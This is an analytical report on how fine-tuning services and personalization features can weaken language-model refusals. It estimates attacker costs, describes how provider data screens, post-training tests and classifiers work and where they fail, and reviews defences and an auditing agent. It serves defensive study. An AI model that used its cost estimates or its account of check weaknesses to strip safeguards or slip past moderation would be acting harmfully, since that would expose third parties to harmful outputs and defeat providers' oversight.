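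A chat user can't tell from one answer whether personalization has had an effect, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Someone who wants only one answer doesn't need to know, but someone who spends months building up a history would want to know whether it was working. Finding out means sending the provider hundreds of harmful requests. Distinguishing a 14.5% compliance rate from a 29.3% one takes about 120 harmful questions with memory and another 120 without, given a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. But a handful would be enough to detect a change as large as the one in the 2023 experiment.

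With per-user adapters, an attacker's main expense could be labour. In the Alpaca experiment with LoRA, it took 5,000 ordinary examples to weaken refusals substantially. At 500 tokens each, one training pass over them would cost $62.50 on GPT-4.1. Producing 5,000 chat exchanges by hand, at a minute each, would take 83 hours, worth nearly $1,700 at $20 an hour. A chat history chosen to weaken refusals might be much shorter, but no experiment has tested this.

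### The numbers nobody has published

No provider publishes $q$, the most important input in the example. OpenAI describes the categories in which it tests tuned models, but not how many models fail or how many of those failures came from deliberate attempts. No one has published how often providers close an account after blocking a job, what it would cost to replace an account with fine-tuning rights, or how much work a skilled attacker needs to do to get past today's checks.

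Even less is known about personalization. Public research doesn't show how many interactions a deliberate attempt takes in ChatGPT or Gemini, how much it increases compliance with harmful requests, or how often the user loses an account. The $1.71 estimate combines a measured compliance rate from an older model with a guess about labour and an assumption that the attacker never loses an account. It could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

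Providers could measure most of this themselves. Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer hire a red team, a group that attacks a system so that its developer can fix it. The team tries to get a fixed set of harmful requests fulfilled, and the developer records how long they spend. The developer doesn't ban them during the test. Instead, a second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and return after a ban, and the developer adds that time for each ban the first team would have received. The proposal covers an ordinary AI assistant, but a provider could run the same test on a fine-tuning service and a memory feature, using the same requests for both.

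Time may also be a better measure than money. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The $306 in the example is about 1% of that budget. Spending it would hardly deter a determined novice, although losing four accounts might.

### Downloadable models limit what either route is worth

An attacker can avoid these checks by downloading an open model and training it on hardware she controls. No model provider examines her data or tests the result, and she has no account with the developer to lose. In the formula, $q$ and $A$ are both zero, so her only costs are computing and labour.

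In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor (GPU) to fine-tune the 70-billion-weight model. Its refusal rate fell to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, and it kept its general abilities.

The best open models are now too large for one GPU. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), written for a company that rents out such GPUs, gives a price of $1.30 an hour for one. At that price, just holding the weights in memory would cost about $23 an hour, and training needs more memory than that.

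Hosted tuning services supply the hardware. Thinking Machines, an AI company, runs one called Tinker. The prices below come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and OpenAI's price list.

| Model | Service | Price per million training tokens | The 50,000-token job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | $25.00 | $1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | $5.00 | $0.25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tinker | $32.00 | $1.60 |
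| Kimi K2.6 | Tinker | $4.84 | $0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Tinker | $0.737 | $0.04 |

Switching services is also easy. Fireworks, another company that tunes open models, accepts training files in OpenAI's format without conversion, according to its *Managed Training Overview*. This helps businesses losing access to OpenAI's service and would also help an attacker in the same position.

A hosted service can still screen its customers. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow but don't require the company to monitor what customers do, and allow it to suspend them. They also let customers download their tuned versions of certain open models. At OpenAI, closing a customer's account takes the tuned model away, but a customer who has downloaded one from Thinking Machines keeps it. A service that offers downloads therefore has to catch misuse before the customer takes the weights.

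Tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro on such a service would cost her about $22, including the same $20 of labour, if no one blocked her. Tuning GPT-4.1 in the earlier example cost $306, so paying the extra $285 or so makes sense only if the closed model is worth that much more to her.

Fine-tuning a closed model gives an attacker less of an advantage in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open and closed models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. No closed model had reached 337 before September 2026, so Kimi outscores GPT-4.1, the August 2025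 version of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all came out before then. These three are among the newest closed models that customers can tune.

So stricter checks on tuning those models would mostly send capable attackers elsewhere. They would still protect customers who weaken refusals by accident, and stop attackers who don't know about the alternatives or can't use them.

Personalization works with the newest closed models, which are about three months ahead of the best open one by Raschka's measure. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Suppose a tuned open model complies with 90% of harmful requests and a personalized assistant with 29.3%, the best case for memory above. The assistant's answers must then be usable about three times as often to give the attacker the same chance of success. If 20% of the open model's answers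 worked, for instance, more than 61% of the assistant's would have to. A lead of three or four months might produce that large a difference on tasks at the limit of what models can do, but probably not on easier ones.

Both indices measure general ability, and the gap could be much wider for particular dangerous skills. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard once weights are public. It trained versions of its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models. It is also studying whether developers can keep specialised dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. If that works and developers of open models adopt it, an attacker would gain less from a downloaded model, and access to closed models through fine-tuning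 or personalization would become more valuable to her.

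## Where moderation sits in each route

An attacker who stays with a closed model has to get past the provider's checks, which the provider applies to a fine-tuning job in a fixed order. In a 2026 complaint on OpenAI's forum, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer posted the event log of one job. OpenAI's service validated the training file, queued the job, trained the model, saved copies during training, created the finished model, and only then began to evaluate it against the company's usage policies. Once a model has passed, classifiers may still check each request the customer sends to it.

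A personalization pipeline has no fixed sequence of stages, because the user chats, the system learns and the model answers over the same weeks. A provider can run most of the same checks as in a fine-tuning API, but it has to put them in different places.

### Screening the uploaded file

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers its GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes an automatic check for four kinds of harmful content before training starts: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds any above a set severity level, the job fails, the customer gets a message listing the categories that caused the failure, and Microsoft charges nothing. Customers can't change the thresholds.

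Waiving the fee is fair to a customer who didn't know her file had a problem, and it barely weakens Microsoft's deterrence against attackers. The attacker in the earlier example made five attempts at $1.25 each. If she paid only for the one that succeeded, she would save $5 out of about $306.

OpenAI has screened training files since it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023. At that time, it passed the data through its Moderation API and a second system based on GPT-4, according to ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance*. According to a more recent error message, which a customer quotes in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, OpenAI rejects a file if it contains too many examples that violate the company's usage policies or if it attempts to create a model whose outputs would violate them.

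A screen like this can stop a file of openly harmful examples before training starts, but it can't prevent the damage that training on ordinary data such as Alpaca does to a model's safeguards. An older forum post, *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, may describe such damage. The customer had run every prompt in the dataset through OpenAI's moderation service before training, yet the tuned model still occasionally produced discriminatory or violent language. The customer suspected that the service had missed some abusive material, but ordinary training could also have weakened the model's refusals. The post doesn't give enough detail to tell which happened.

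Customers also complain that the screens block harmless work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, wrote that Microsoft had approved her organization to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but the data screen still rejected its training file for violence. She said the organization needed the flagged examples to build a classifier, which is plausible because a system that recognises violent text must learn from some. The approval didn't help because Microsoft keeps the screen separate from customers' filter settings.

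The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* reported that OpenAI had rejected a dataset for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after accepting it for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged none of it at a very strict setting. Another customer in the thread objected to spending time and money on a dataset only to have OpenAI block it a month later. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect these files, so the posts are much stronger evidence of customers' frustration than of errors in the screen.

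Some false alarms are unavoidable, though. If a screen wrongly flagged one harmless example in a thousand, a clean file of 5,000 examples would contain about five flagged ones, and a provider that rejected every file with a flag would reject more than 99% of clean files of that size. The provider therefore has to tolerate a few flags, so it can't rely on the screen to have removed everything harmful before training.

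### Antibody: making harmful examples hard to learn from

Because the provider runs the training, it can also change how much the model learns from data that passes the screen. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages, first before any customer arrives and then during the customer's fine-tuning job.

In the first stage, the provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests, as usual, but also prepares it for later harmful training. It needs a set of harmful requests with harmful answers. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$ be the SFT loss on that set, which is high when the model with weights $\theta$ finds the harmful answers unlikely. Nguyen and colleagues measure how far a small change in the weights could lower it:

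$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

The minimum covers all weights $\phi$ within a short distance $\rho$ of the present ones. The provider trains the model to make this difference small, while the refusal training keeps $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ high. The loss is then high and nearly flat around the present weights, so harmful answers are unlikely and a small step in any direction barely changes that. Because training follows the slope of the loss, harmful examples in a customer's file have little effect at first.

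Small effects can still add up over thousands of steps. In the second stage, the provider therefore gives each example $i$ in a batch a weight, based on whether the model finds the customer's answer $y_i$ more or less likely than a standard refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the request, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau$ at 1, an example that scores 2 has about 55 times the weight of one that scores −2. For a harmful request, a model with intact refusals assigns the refusal a higher probability, so $r_i$ is low and the example gets little weight, which helps protect the model during training.

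This protection would fail if the model's refusals weakened during the job. To prevent that, Nguyen and colleagues also simulate a small step of harmful training in the first stage and teach the model to keep refusing after it.

The method was tested on Llama-2-7B with training files in which 20% of the examples were harmful. A moderation model then judged the answers to 699 harmful requests, and the harmful-compliance rate here is the share of answers it flagged.

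| Customer's task | Ordinary SFT | Antibody |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 36.3% | 1.5% |
| Sorting news by topic | 34.6% | 1.2% |
| School mathematics | 23.9% | 1.2% |
| General instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% |
| Average | 33.6% | 7.0% |

The models also learned their tasks about as well as with ordinary training. On the mathematics task, the plateau alone reduced harmful compliance to 13.0%, adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%, and the simulated attack accounted for the rest of the reduction.

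The weakest result was on general instructions, the task most relevant to chat assistants. Nearly a quarter of the answers were still harmful, compared with 11.4% for Lisa, an older defence that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples. A harmful request probably stands out less among varied instructions than among mathematics problems, but the cause is unclear because the researchers also trained for 100 passes on this task instead of 20 and ran the experiment only once.

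The weights also add up to one within each batch, so they can shift learning from harmful examples to harmless ones only if the batch contains both. Nguyen and colleagues tested files with up to 25% harmful examples. If every example in a file were harmful, the data screen would have to stop the file or the plateau would have to withstand it.

### Surgery: a penalty inside the attention heads

Surgery, the defence from Liu and colleagues, works only during the customer's fine-tuning job and needs no special preparation of the model. It uses attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads put a large share of their attention on one token, usually the first, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

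Liu and colleagues first measure a head's sink value $\alpha_h$, the average attention that the other tokens pay to the sink. They measure it on harmful requests with harmful answers and again on harmful requests with refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

$$d_h=\alpha_h(\text{harmful answers})-\alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

About half the heads in a model had a positive divergence and half a negative one. As the researchers raised the harmful share of the training data from zero to a half, the number of positive heads rose from 553 to 580 in a model trained with Lisa. They inferred that positive heads are the ones that learn harmful behaviour, and added a penalty for them to the training loss:

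$$\min_{w}\; f(w)+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\max(0,d_h)$$

The term $f(w)$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of heads, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the provider's software takes a batch from the customer's file and two batches of its own, one of harmful answers and one of refusals. It calculates the divergences from its own batches, then updates the weights both to learn the task and to lower any positive divergence. After training, more than 96% of the heads had moved in the negative direction.

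Surgery reduced Llama3-8B's harmful compliance rate from 27.6% under ordinary training to 8.9% when 100 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 64.7% to 68.5%. When the file contained no harmful examples, the method still cut the harmful compliance rate from 15.1% to 5.5%, so it can reduce some of the damage that no data screen could detect. It added about three minutes to a job that took roughly eleven minutes.

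The explanation is less convincing than the results. A shift of 27 heads is small, and the paper gives contradictory accounts of what happened when the researchers switched positive heads off. The penalty could work for some other reason, such as keeping the model exposed to refusals throughout training. A provider can still use the penalty without knowing exactly why it works, but it would be harder to predict where it might fail.

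Both defences assume that the provider controls the training and has its own sets of harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. A hosted service meets these conditions, but a customer who downloads the weights can leave the defence out. Stanford HAI has warned that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, and defences like these are one way for providers to restore some of the difference in risk.

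Both methods protected less well when the learning rate, which determines the size of each training step, was much higher than usual, so a service that lets customers set it should limit its range. The tests covered only SFT on open models with up to 14 billion weights. Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's documentation describes a defence of this kind.

### Testing the finished model

The provider can test the new model with harmful questions before the customer uses it, whatever happened in training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists the 13 categories it tests. Hate, self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data have two categories each, and the other five are threatening harassment, violence, illicit acts, propaganda and advice that violates policy. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many test examples fail in any one category.

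Fine-tuning can weaken refusals much more in some areas than in others, so a separate threshold for each area catches losses that an average would hide. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and checks the conversation for the same four kinds of content as its data screen. As with the screen, Microsoft doesn't charge for a model it blocks.

Unlike the data screen, this test can catch a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests after training on ordinary data. Because the weights don't change after the test, the provider can assume the model it approved is the one the customer will use.

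The test covers only a sample of the questions a model could be asked, so it can pass unsafe models and block acceptable ones. Neither company publishes its number of questions or its thresholds, but a made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose a provider asks 100 questions in each category and blocks a model that fails more than five in any one category. A model that would fail 10% of all possible questions in one category has about a 6% chance of passing there. An acceptable model that would fail 2% has only a 1.5% chance of being blocked in any single category, but across 13 independent categories the chance rises to about 18%. Asking more questions reduces both kinds of error but takes more computing. It doesn't help if the model has changed only on subjects the test doesn't cover.

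Random variation like this could make the same dataset pass one month and fail the next. A customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* reported this with GPT-4.1 mini, with all settings unchanged. But a reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent it from happening again, which points to a fault in the service instead. For the customer whose log shows the order of checks, training finished on three jobs with two different models, but the safety test stopped with an internal error and ran out of retries. These customers' models may have been safe, but from outside the result looked much like a failed test. The complaints don't show how often this happens, because customers whose jobs succeed have no reason to post.

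OpenAI gives the customer the names of the failed categories and suggests using them to decide what to fix. Honest customers need this information, but an attacker can also learn something about the test from it.

### Classifiers on later requests

Request classifiers work on the deployed model. OpenAI may hold back a suspicious user's answers from GPT-5 and later models for extra checks, and the user sees none of an answer that fails them. According to OpenAI's documentation, its safety checks apply to all fine-tuned models, but for those models the documentation refers customers to the 13-category test, so it is unclear how far the classifiers cover the GPT-4.1 models that some customers can still fine-tune.

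A classifier can catch harm that the earlier tests missed, since it examines what the customer is really asking. But the more refusals a model has lost, the more depends on it. If the model complies with a share $c$ of harmful requests, and the classifier blocks a share $d$ of the harmful answers, then the share that reaches the user is

$$c\,(1-d)$$

Suppose the classifier blocks 95% of harmful answers. If the original model complies with 2% of harmful requests, one harmful answer gets through per 1,000 requests. That rises to 45 for a fine-tuned model that complies 90% of the time, and to about 15 for an assistant that complies 29.3% of the time, the highest rate for GPT-4o with memory. The same classifier covers both routes, but the fine-tuned and personalized models are still less safe than the original.

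### The same checks in a personalization pipeline

The classifier carries over unchanged because a provider can moderate each conversation whether or not the assistant remembers the user, but the other checks need adapting.

| Check | In a fine-tuning job | In a personalization pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole file, before training | Each memory or rating, before the system stores or learns it |
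| Training | The provider can change how the model learns | Possible for reward models and adapters; memory involves no training |
| Finished model | One test before deployment | No final version; the provider can test sample users or retest after updates |
| Requests | Each request and answer | Each request and answer |

A provider that moderates conversations must decide whether its classifier should read the user's memories, a choice that fine-tuning providers don't face. PS-Bench showed that harmless memories can make a harmful request look innocent to a model, and a classifier that reads them could presumably make the same mistake. A classifier that reads only the request can't be misled by the memories, but it will miss harm that only they reveal, such as a dosage question from someone who has described wanting to hurt themselves. A provider could run both versions and look more closely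 when they disagree, though no study cited here has tried this.

The provider can also filter preferences before the system learns them. For example, a user's thumbs-down on a refusal to say which plants are poisonous to dogs helps correct over-refusal, but a thumbs-down on a refusal to help with a crime would teach the reward model that she prefers compliance. A classifier could judge the original request, keeping the first rating and discarding the second. However, this catches only ratings that look harmful individually. A long history of harmless ratings could still weaken the safeguards, just as fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca dataset does.

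The test of the finished model is the hardest check to replace. A user's memory changes from one chat to the next, so any approval would soon be out of date. Testing every user would also be expensive. With 100 questions in each of 13 categories, each round of testing would require 1,300 answers per user, or 1.3 billion for a million users. Testing a few hundred sample profiles is more realistic. PS-Bench found large differences between users, so the sample should include unusual histories and people in distress as well as typical customers.

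### Keeping the safety limit where a user can't change it

A provider can't approve every personalized version, so some researchers put the safety limit outside the part that adapts. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant with both a careful memory and a separate limit.

An assistant may have stored the belief that a user likes detailed explanations, and then receive a statement that she wants short ones. A small model turns the new statement into a structured record, which includes where it came from and whether it applies everywhere or only to one project. A second component, the gate, can then keep the old belief, add the new one, replace the old one, limit it to a particular context, quarantine the claim or ask the user. A quarantined claim can't influence any answer, and the system drops it after about two weeks unless something confirms it. Without new evidence,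 a belief about a lasting preference loses half its strength in about ten weeks, and one about a passing goal does so in less than a day and a half.

The gate is meant to stop outsiders from planting false preferences, for instance in a web page that the assistant reads. Such attempts succeeded 11.5% of the time in the main tests and 24.7% of the time against an attacker who adapted to the defence. Planted preferences are a serious problem, but in this comparison the attacker is the user herself, who genuinely wants fewer refusals. If asked to confirm that preference, she can do so truthfully.

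The limit is therefore the part that matters here. The assistant writes eight candidate answers. One model scores how much the user would like each answer, $r_p$, and a separate classifier that never sees the memory scores its risk, $r_s$. The assistant then picks

$$y^*=\arg\max_{y}\;\big(\alpha\,r_p(y)-\beta\,r_s(y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_s(y)\le\tau_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weigh liking against risk. If every candidate is too risky, it refuses. Hossain and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, $\beta$ to 2 and the limit $\tau_{\text{safe}}$ to 0.35. Take a harmful answer with a risk of 0.6 and a harmless one with a risk of 0.1 that the user likes at 0.5. The harmless answer scores 0.3. Without the limit, the harmful one would win as soon as the user liked it at more than 1.5. With the limit, the assistant rejects it however much she would like it. This closes the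 gap in the standard reward formula, in which a large enough preference always outweighs a refusal.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on two open models with 8 billion weights. When a user's wishes conflicted with a safety rule, attacks on the full system succeeded 8.0% of the time. Removing the limit tripled that rate, though the assistant also followed genuine changes in preference four percentage points more often. A simpler memory that favours recent statements used the same limit and risk classifier, but attacks on it succeeded 13.5% of the time. What the assistant remembers evidently still affects which harmful answers get under the limit, so the risk classifier has to be good.

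A provider could also keep a shared safety model beside each user's personal reward model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) examines how a system might learn the shared part from many people's choices. It models each person's preferences over a series of actions as the sum of two scores, one for personal taste and one for a safety penalty that is the same for everyone. If everyone consistently prefers safe behaviour, a single reward model trained on all their choices will also score safe behaviour higher. But the researchers found two problems with adding such a model to a new reward. The balance between the two needs careful tuning, especially if their scores are on different scales, and the shared model may also reflect the tastes of whichever users supplied the most data.

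The first problem is more serious for refusals, because a large personal reward can outweigh safety if safety is only one term in a sum. A provider that learns a shared safety model this way would do better to use it as CAPTURE uses its risk score, to rule out answers before comparing preferences.

Personal limits can also make a system stricter. *SafeCRS* (2026) describes a film and game recommender that treats each user's sensitivities as constraints. The researchers gave 24,408 films and 9,722 games risk scores that depend on a user's traits, and their system recommended almost no films that broke a user's constraints. An attacker gains little from this kind of feature because it can only remove options. A provider could therefore let anyone tighten the limits in ordinary conversation but require more than that before loosening them.

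### Relaxing refusals only for authorized users

*Palette* relaxes refusals in one domain for users whose work requires it. The provider verifies a user's credentials, then loads a small adapter for the domain she may ask about. The adapter stays on the provider's servers, and she can only send requests. Nothing she says in conversation affects which adapter she gets.

The adapters were tested on expert-level questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. With the chemistry adapter, Llama-3.1-8B refused 7.2% of chemistry questions, down from 96.4%. Refusals of cybersecurity questions and general harmful requests hardly changed, but refusals of biology questions fell from 93.3% to 75.2%, so someone approved for chemistry could also get answers to about a quarter of the biology questions. The cybersecurity adapter also lowered refusals of general harmful requests, from 99.3% to 85.2%.

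These extra answers may be less useful than one would expect from the numbers. The adapted models answered 54% of questions correctly on average across the three authorized domains, compared with 7% in the domains the user was not authorized for. Even so, a provider should test each adapter on neighbouring subjects and decide whether a person approved for one subject could be trusted with answers that leak from the others.

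*Compliance2LoRA* works from safety policies instead of domains. A second network takes descriptions of the policies that apply as input and generates a matching LoRA, so a provider with eight policies doesn't need a separate model for each of the $2^8$, or 256, combinations. With all policies on, the safety rate of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model rose from 80.0% to 97.6%. Switching a policy off generally lowered safety in that category, though the model stayed fairly safe on subjects such as violence, which its original training had already taught it to refuse.

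The paper suggests that policies might vary with a user's location, age and preferences. Preferences need different handling because anyone can state one, whereas a provider can at least roughly verify location and age. If stated preferences could switch policies off, an attacker could get the provider to weaken the model's refusals just by asking. The network that generates the LoRA cannot determine whether a request was authorized. *Palette* has the same limitation. It assumes that the provider has already verified the user and calls authorization an open problem.

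Authorization applies moderation to the person rather than the data. This suits professionals whose requests any data screen would flag as harmful, but a mistake in verifying one person can give that person access to a whole restricted domain.

### Which limits should users be able to change?

The case for adjustable limits starts from differences in what people want. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on everyone's averaged preferences produces a model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, the model learns to be direct and serves the 40% badly. A doctor and a patient may also need different information about the same illness. A single standard has to disappoint one of them, and it tends to disappoint most often the people whom the raters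 represent least.

Relaxing some content limits seems unlikely to harm anyone, as when a game includes a rude character. *Palette* includes a test with a game developer who needs mild verbal violence in dialogue but no graphic violence, and a publisher in the Arab world who wants to avoid pork and alcohol. The model handled 46% of the developer's permitted requests properly before adaptation and 88% afterwards.

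One objection to personalization is that if every user has a different model, nobody can audit them or hold the provider to a common standard. Gârbacea answers with what she calls bounded personalization, in which users can change some behaviours while others stay the same for everyone. She would let users change style, tone, level of detail and how the model adjusts to their expertise. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm the user or others must not vary with user preferences. Sensitive and value-laden subjects fall between these two groups and need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned.

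She distinguishes behaviours that mainly affect the user from those that also affect other people. The argument is strong for third parties. Someone who receives a fraudulent message never rated the answer used to write it. If the system learns only from the person who asked, the victim's loss doesn't appear in the data, and more data from the same user won't add it. The provider has to account for that harm some other way, and a fixed limit is the most direct.

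Harm to the user is harder to settle than harm to others. An adult might reasonably want frank information about a dangerous sport or a recreational drug, and refusing it overrides a choice about their own life. But the PS-Bench user who received harmful answers at the highest rate was grieving and relied on the assistant for support. A provider could allow more frankness about risks to the user than about risks to others, while taking more care when a user seems to be in distress.

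Stated expertise is also riskier than its place in the first group implies. An assistant can safely use technical terms with someone who says she is a chemist. But if it also answers questions it would otherwise refuse, it is treating an unverified sentence in memory as a credential. A provider can let a user's description of herself change how the model explains things, but require verified authorization before the model relaxes a refusal that protects other people.

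## What the developer can observe

A limit on answers works even if the developer does not know that someone is trying to get around it. But the developer needs evidence to find such a customer, or to notice that a model has lost its refusals by accident. Personalization pipelines and fine-tuning APIs leave very different kinds of evidence.

After a fine-tuning job, the provider has the whole dataset, the models from before and after training, the settings, the date and the account that paid. None of these changes later. The provider can put the same question to both models, even before the customer gets to use the new one, and any consistent difference comes from the job.

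Personalization leaves a long record of small signals, such as a saved instruction, a thumbs-down or a remark about work, most of which mean little on their own. The state they produce keeps changing, so by the time someone investigates a harmful answer, the system may have rewritten the memory behind it, or the user may have deleted that memory. The provider can't reproduce what happened unless it saved a copy of the full prompt.

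One advantage of memory for an investigator is that the weights stay the same, so the provider can measure what the memory contributed by asking a question with and without the stored text. With a per-user adapter, the provider can do the same by switching the adapter off, provided it kept the version that gave the answer.

| Evidence | Fine-tuning job | Personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One dataset, fixed when training starts | Messages, ratings and instructions that build up over months |
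| Model before | The starting model | The shared model without the user's data |
| Model after | One finished model | A state that changes with use |
| Date | The day of the job | No single date |
| Who caused the change | The customer who ordered the job | The user, along with the software that chose what to store or learn |

### When the record stays on the user's device

Some personalization systems keep the user's data away from the developer on purpose. In federated learning, each phone or hospital computer trains a small adapter on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a central server. The server averages the changes from all $K$ participants and sends the result back for the next round:

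$$\Delta\theta_{\text{agg}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta\theta_k$$

Many systems add secure aggregation, which hides even the individual changes $\Delta\theta_k$ and gives the server only their total.

*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) argues that federated personalization can conceal a gradual loss of safety. To measure the loss, a developer would have to score how well each person's model follows a rule, such as refusing to help with crimes, but the score depends on the model's answers, which never leave the device. An average over all users would barely reflect a few unsafe models. If 10 models in 10,000 complied with 90% of harmful requests and the rest with 2%, the average would be about 2.1%. Small losses can also build up, because each round of training starts from the previous round's result.

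Oh and Bui reviewed 12 benchmarks to see whether existing tests could find such failures. Four of the six designed for centralized models measure loss of safety directly, but they need access to the model. None of the six federated benchmarks measures it directly, and only one covers it in part. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these failures happen. It is also about accidental failures, though the same lack of visibility would presumably hide a deliberate attempt to remove safeguards.

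Training on the device also puts the model on the attacker's phone, where she may be able to retrain it herself, much as she could retrain an open model she had downloaded.

A hosted provider can lose evidence through its own privacy rules, for example if it promises not to keep conversations or erases a memory as soon as the user deletes it. Users have good reasons to want both protections. The provider could still keep some statistics without keeping the text, such as the share of harmful test questions the personalized assistant answered on a given day.

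A developer may be able to inspect each user's weight changes but not the data, as in some forms of federated training. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated federated training of Llama-3.1-8B with some malicious participants. A judge model rated 75.8% of the final model's answers to harmful requests as safe when all participants were honest, 20.8% when 20% were malicious, and 14.8% when 30% were. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to distinguish honest from malicious LoRA changes, using only those in the model's first layer. When the server gave less weight to suspicious participants, the rate of safe answers with 30% malicious participants rose to between 66.0% and 77.1%, depending on the version of the defence.

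These attacks damaged a shared model rather than the attacker's own, but the results suggest that harmful training leaves a pattern in one person's adapter that a developer could find without reading any conversations. The classifier became less reliable in later rounds as the updates drifted, so a service whose users stay for years would probably have to keep retraining it. The classifier also needs to see each user's update, which secure aggregation hides.

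### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

The complete record of a fine-tuning job makes a much more thorough investigation possible. In October 2025, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* tested whether an AI agent could carry one out. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no special training. It had access to the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and it could use up to six tools:

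- reading the dataset one line at a time
- getting a summary of the whole dataset from another model
- putting the same question to both models
- running a standard test of 330 harmful questions, the same set that Qi and colleagues used in 2023
- adapting that test to what it had found in the dataset
- writing and running Python code

The agent could use these tools in any order and for any length of time, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 with reasons. A provider would set a threshold and treat jobs that scored above it as attacks.

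The researchers collected eight attacks from earlier work and ran them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. All eight got past the checks in place at the time. For comparison, they trained five benign models, one each on Alpaca, HelpSteer (a collection of helpful answers), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in total.

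When the agent had all six tools, about 90 of its 160 audits of malicious models reached the alarm score (a detection rate of 56.2%), as did one of its 100 audits of benign models (a false-positive rate of 1%). The agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, but some much more often than others.

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
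|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful-question test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools except Python | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The dataset was the most useful piece of evidence. Without it, the agent found almost nothing by questioning the two models, because it didn't know what to ask. The standard test did better but missed about four attacks in five at a 1% false-alarm rate. Like the standard test, OpenAI's 13-category test is a fixed set of questions. These attacks are a hard sample, though, because the researchers chose ones that existing checks had missed.

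With 100 benign audits for each set of tools, the 1% false-alarm rate depends on a single false alarm, so the true rate could easily be 5%. It could be even higher, because these were repeated audits of just five models and real customers' jobs vary far more. This imprecision also explains the odd jump in the table from 4.2% to 56.2% when the agent gained Python, since the two sets of tools perform almost equally at a 5% false-alarm rate.

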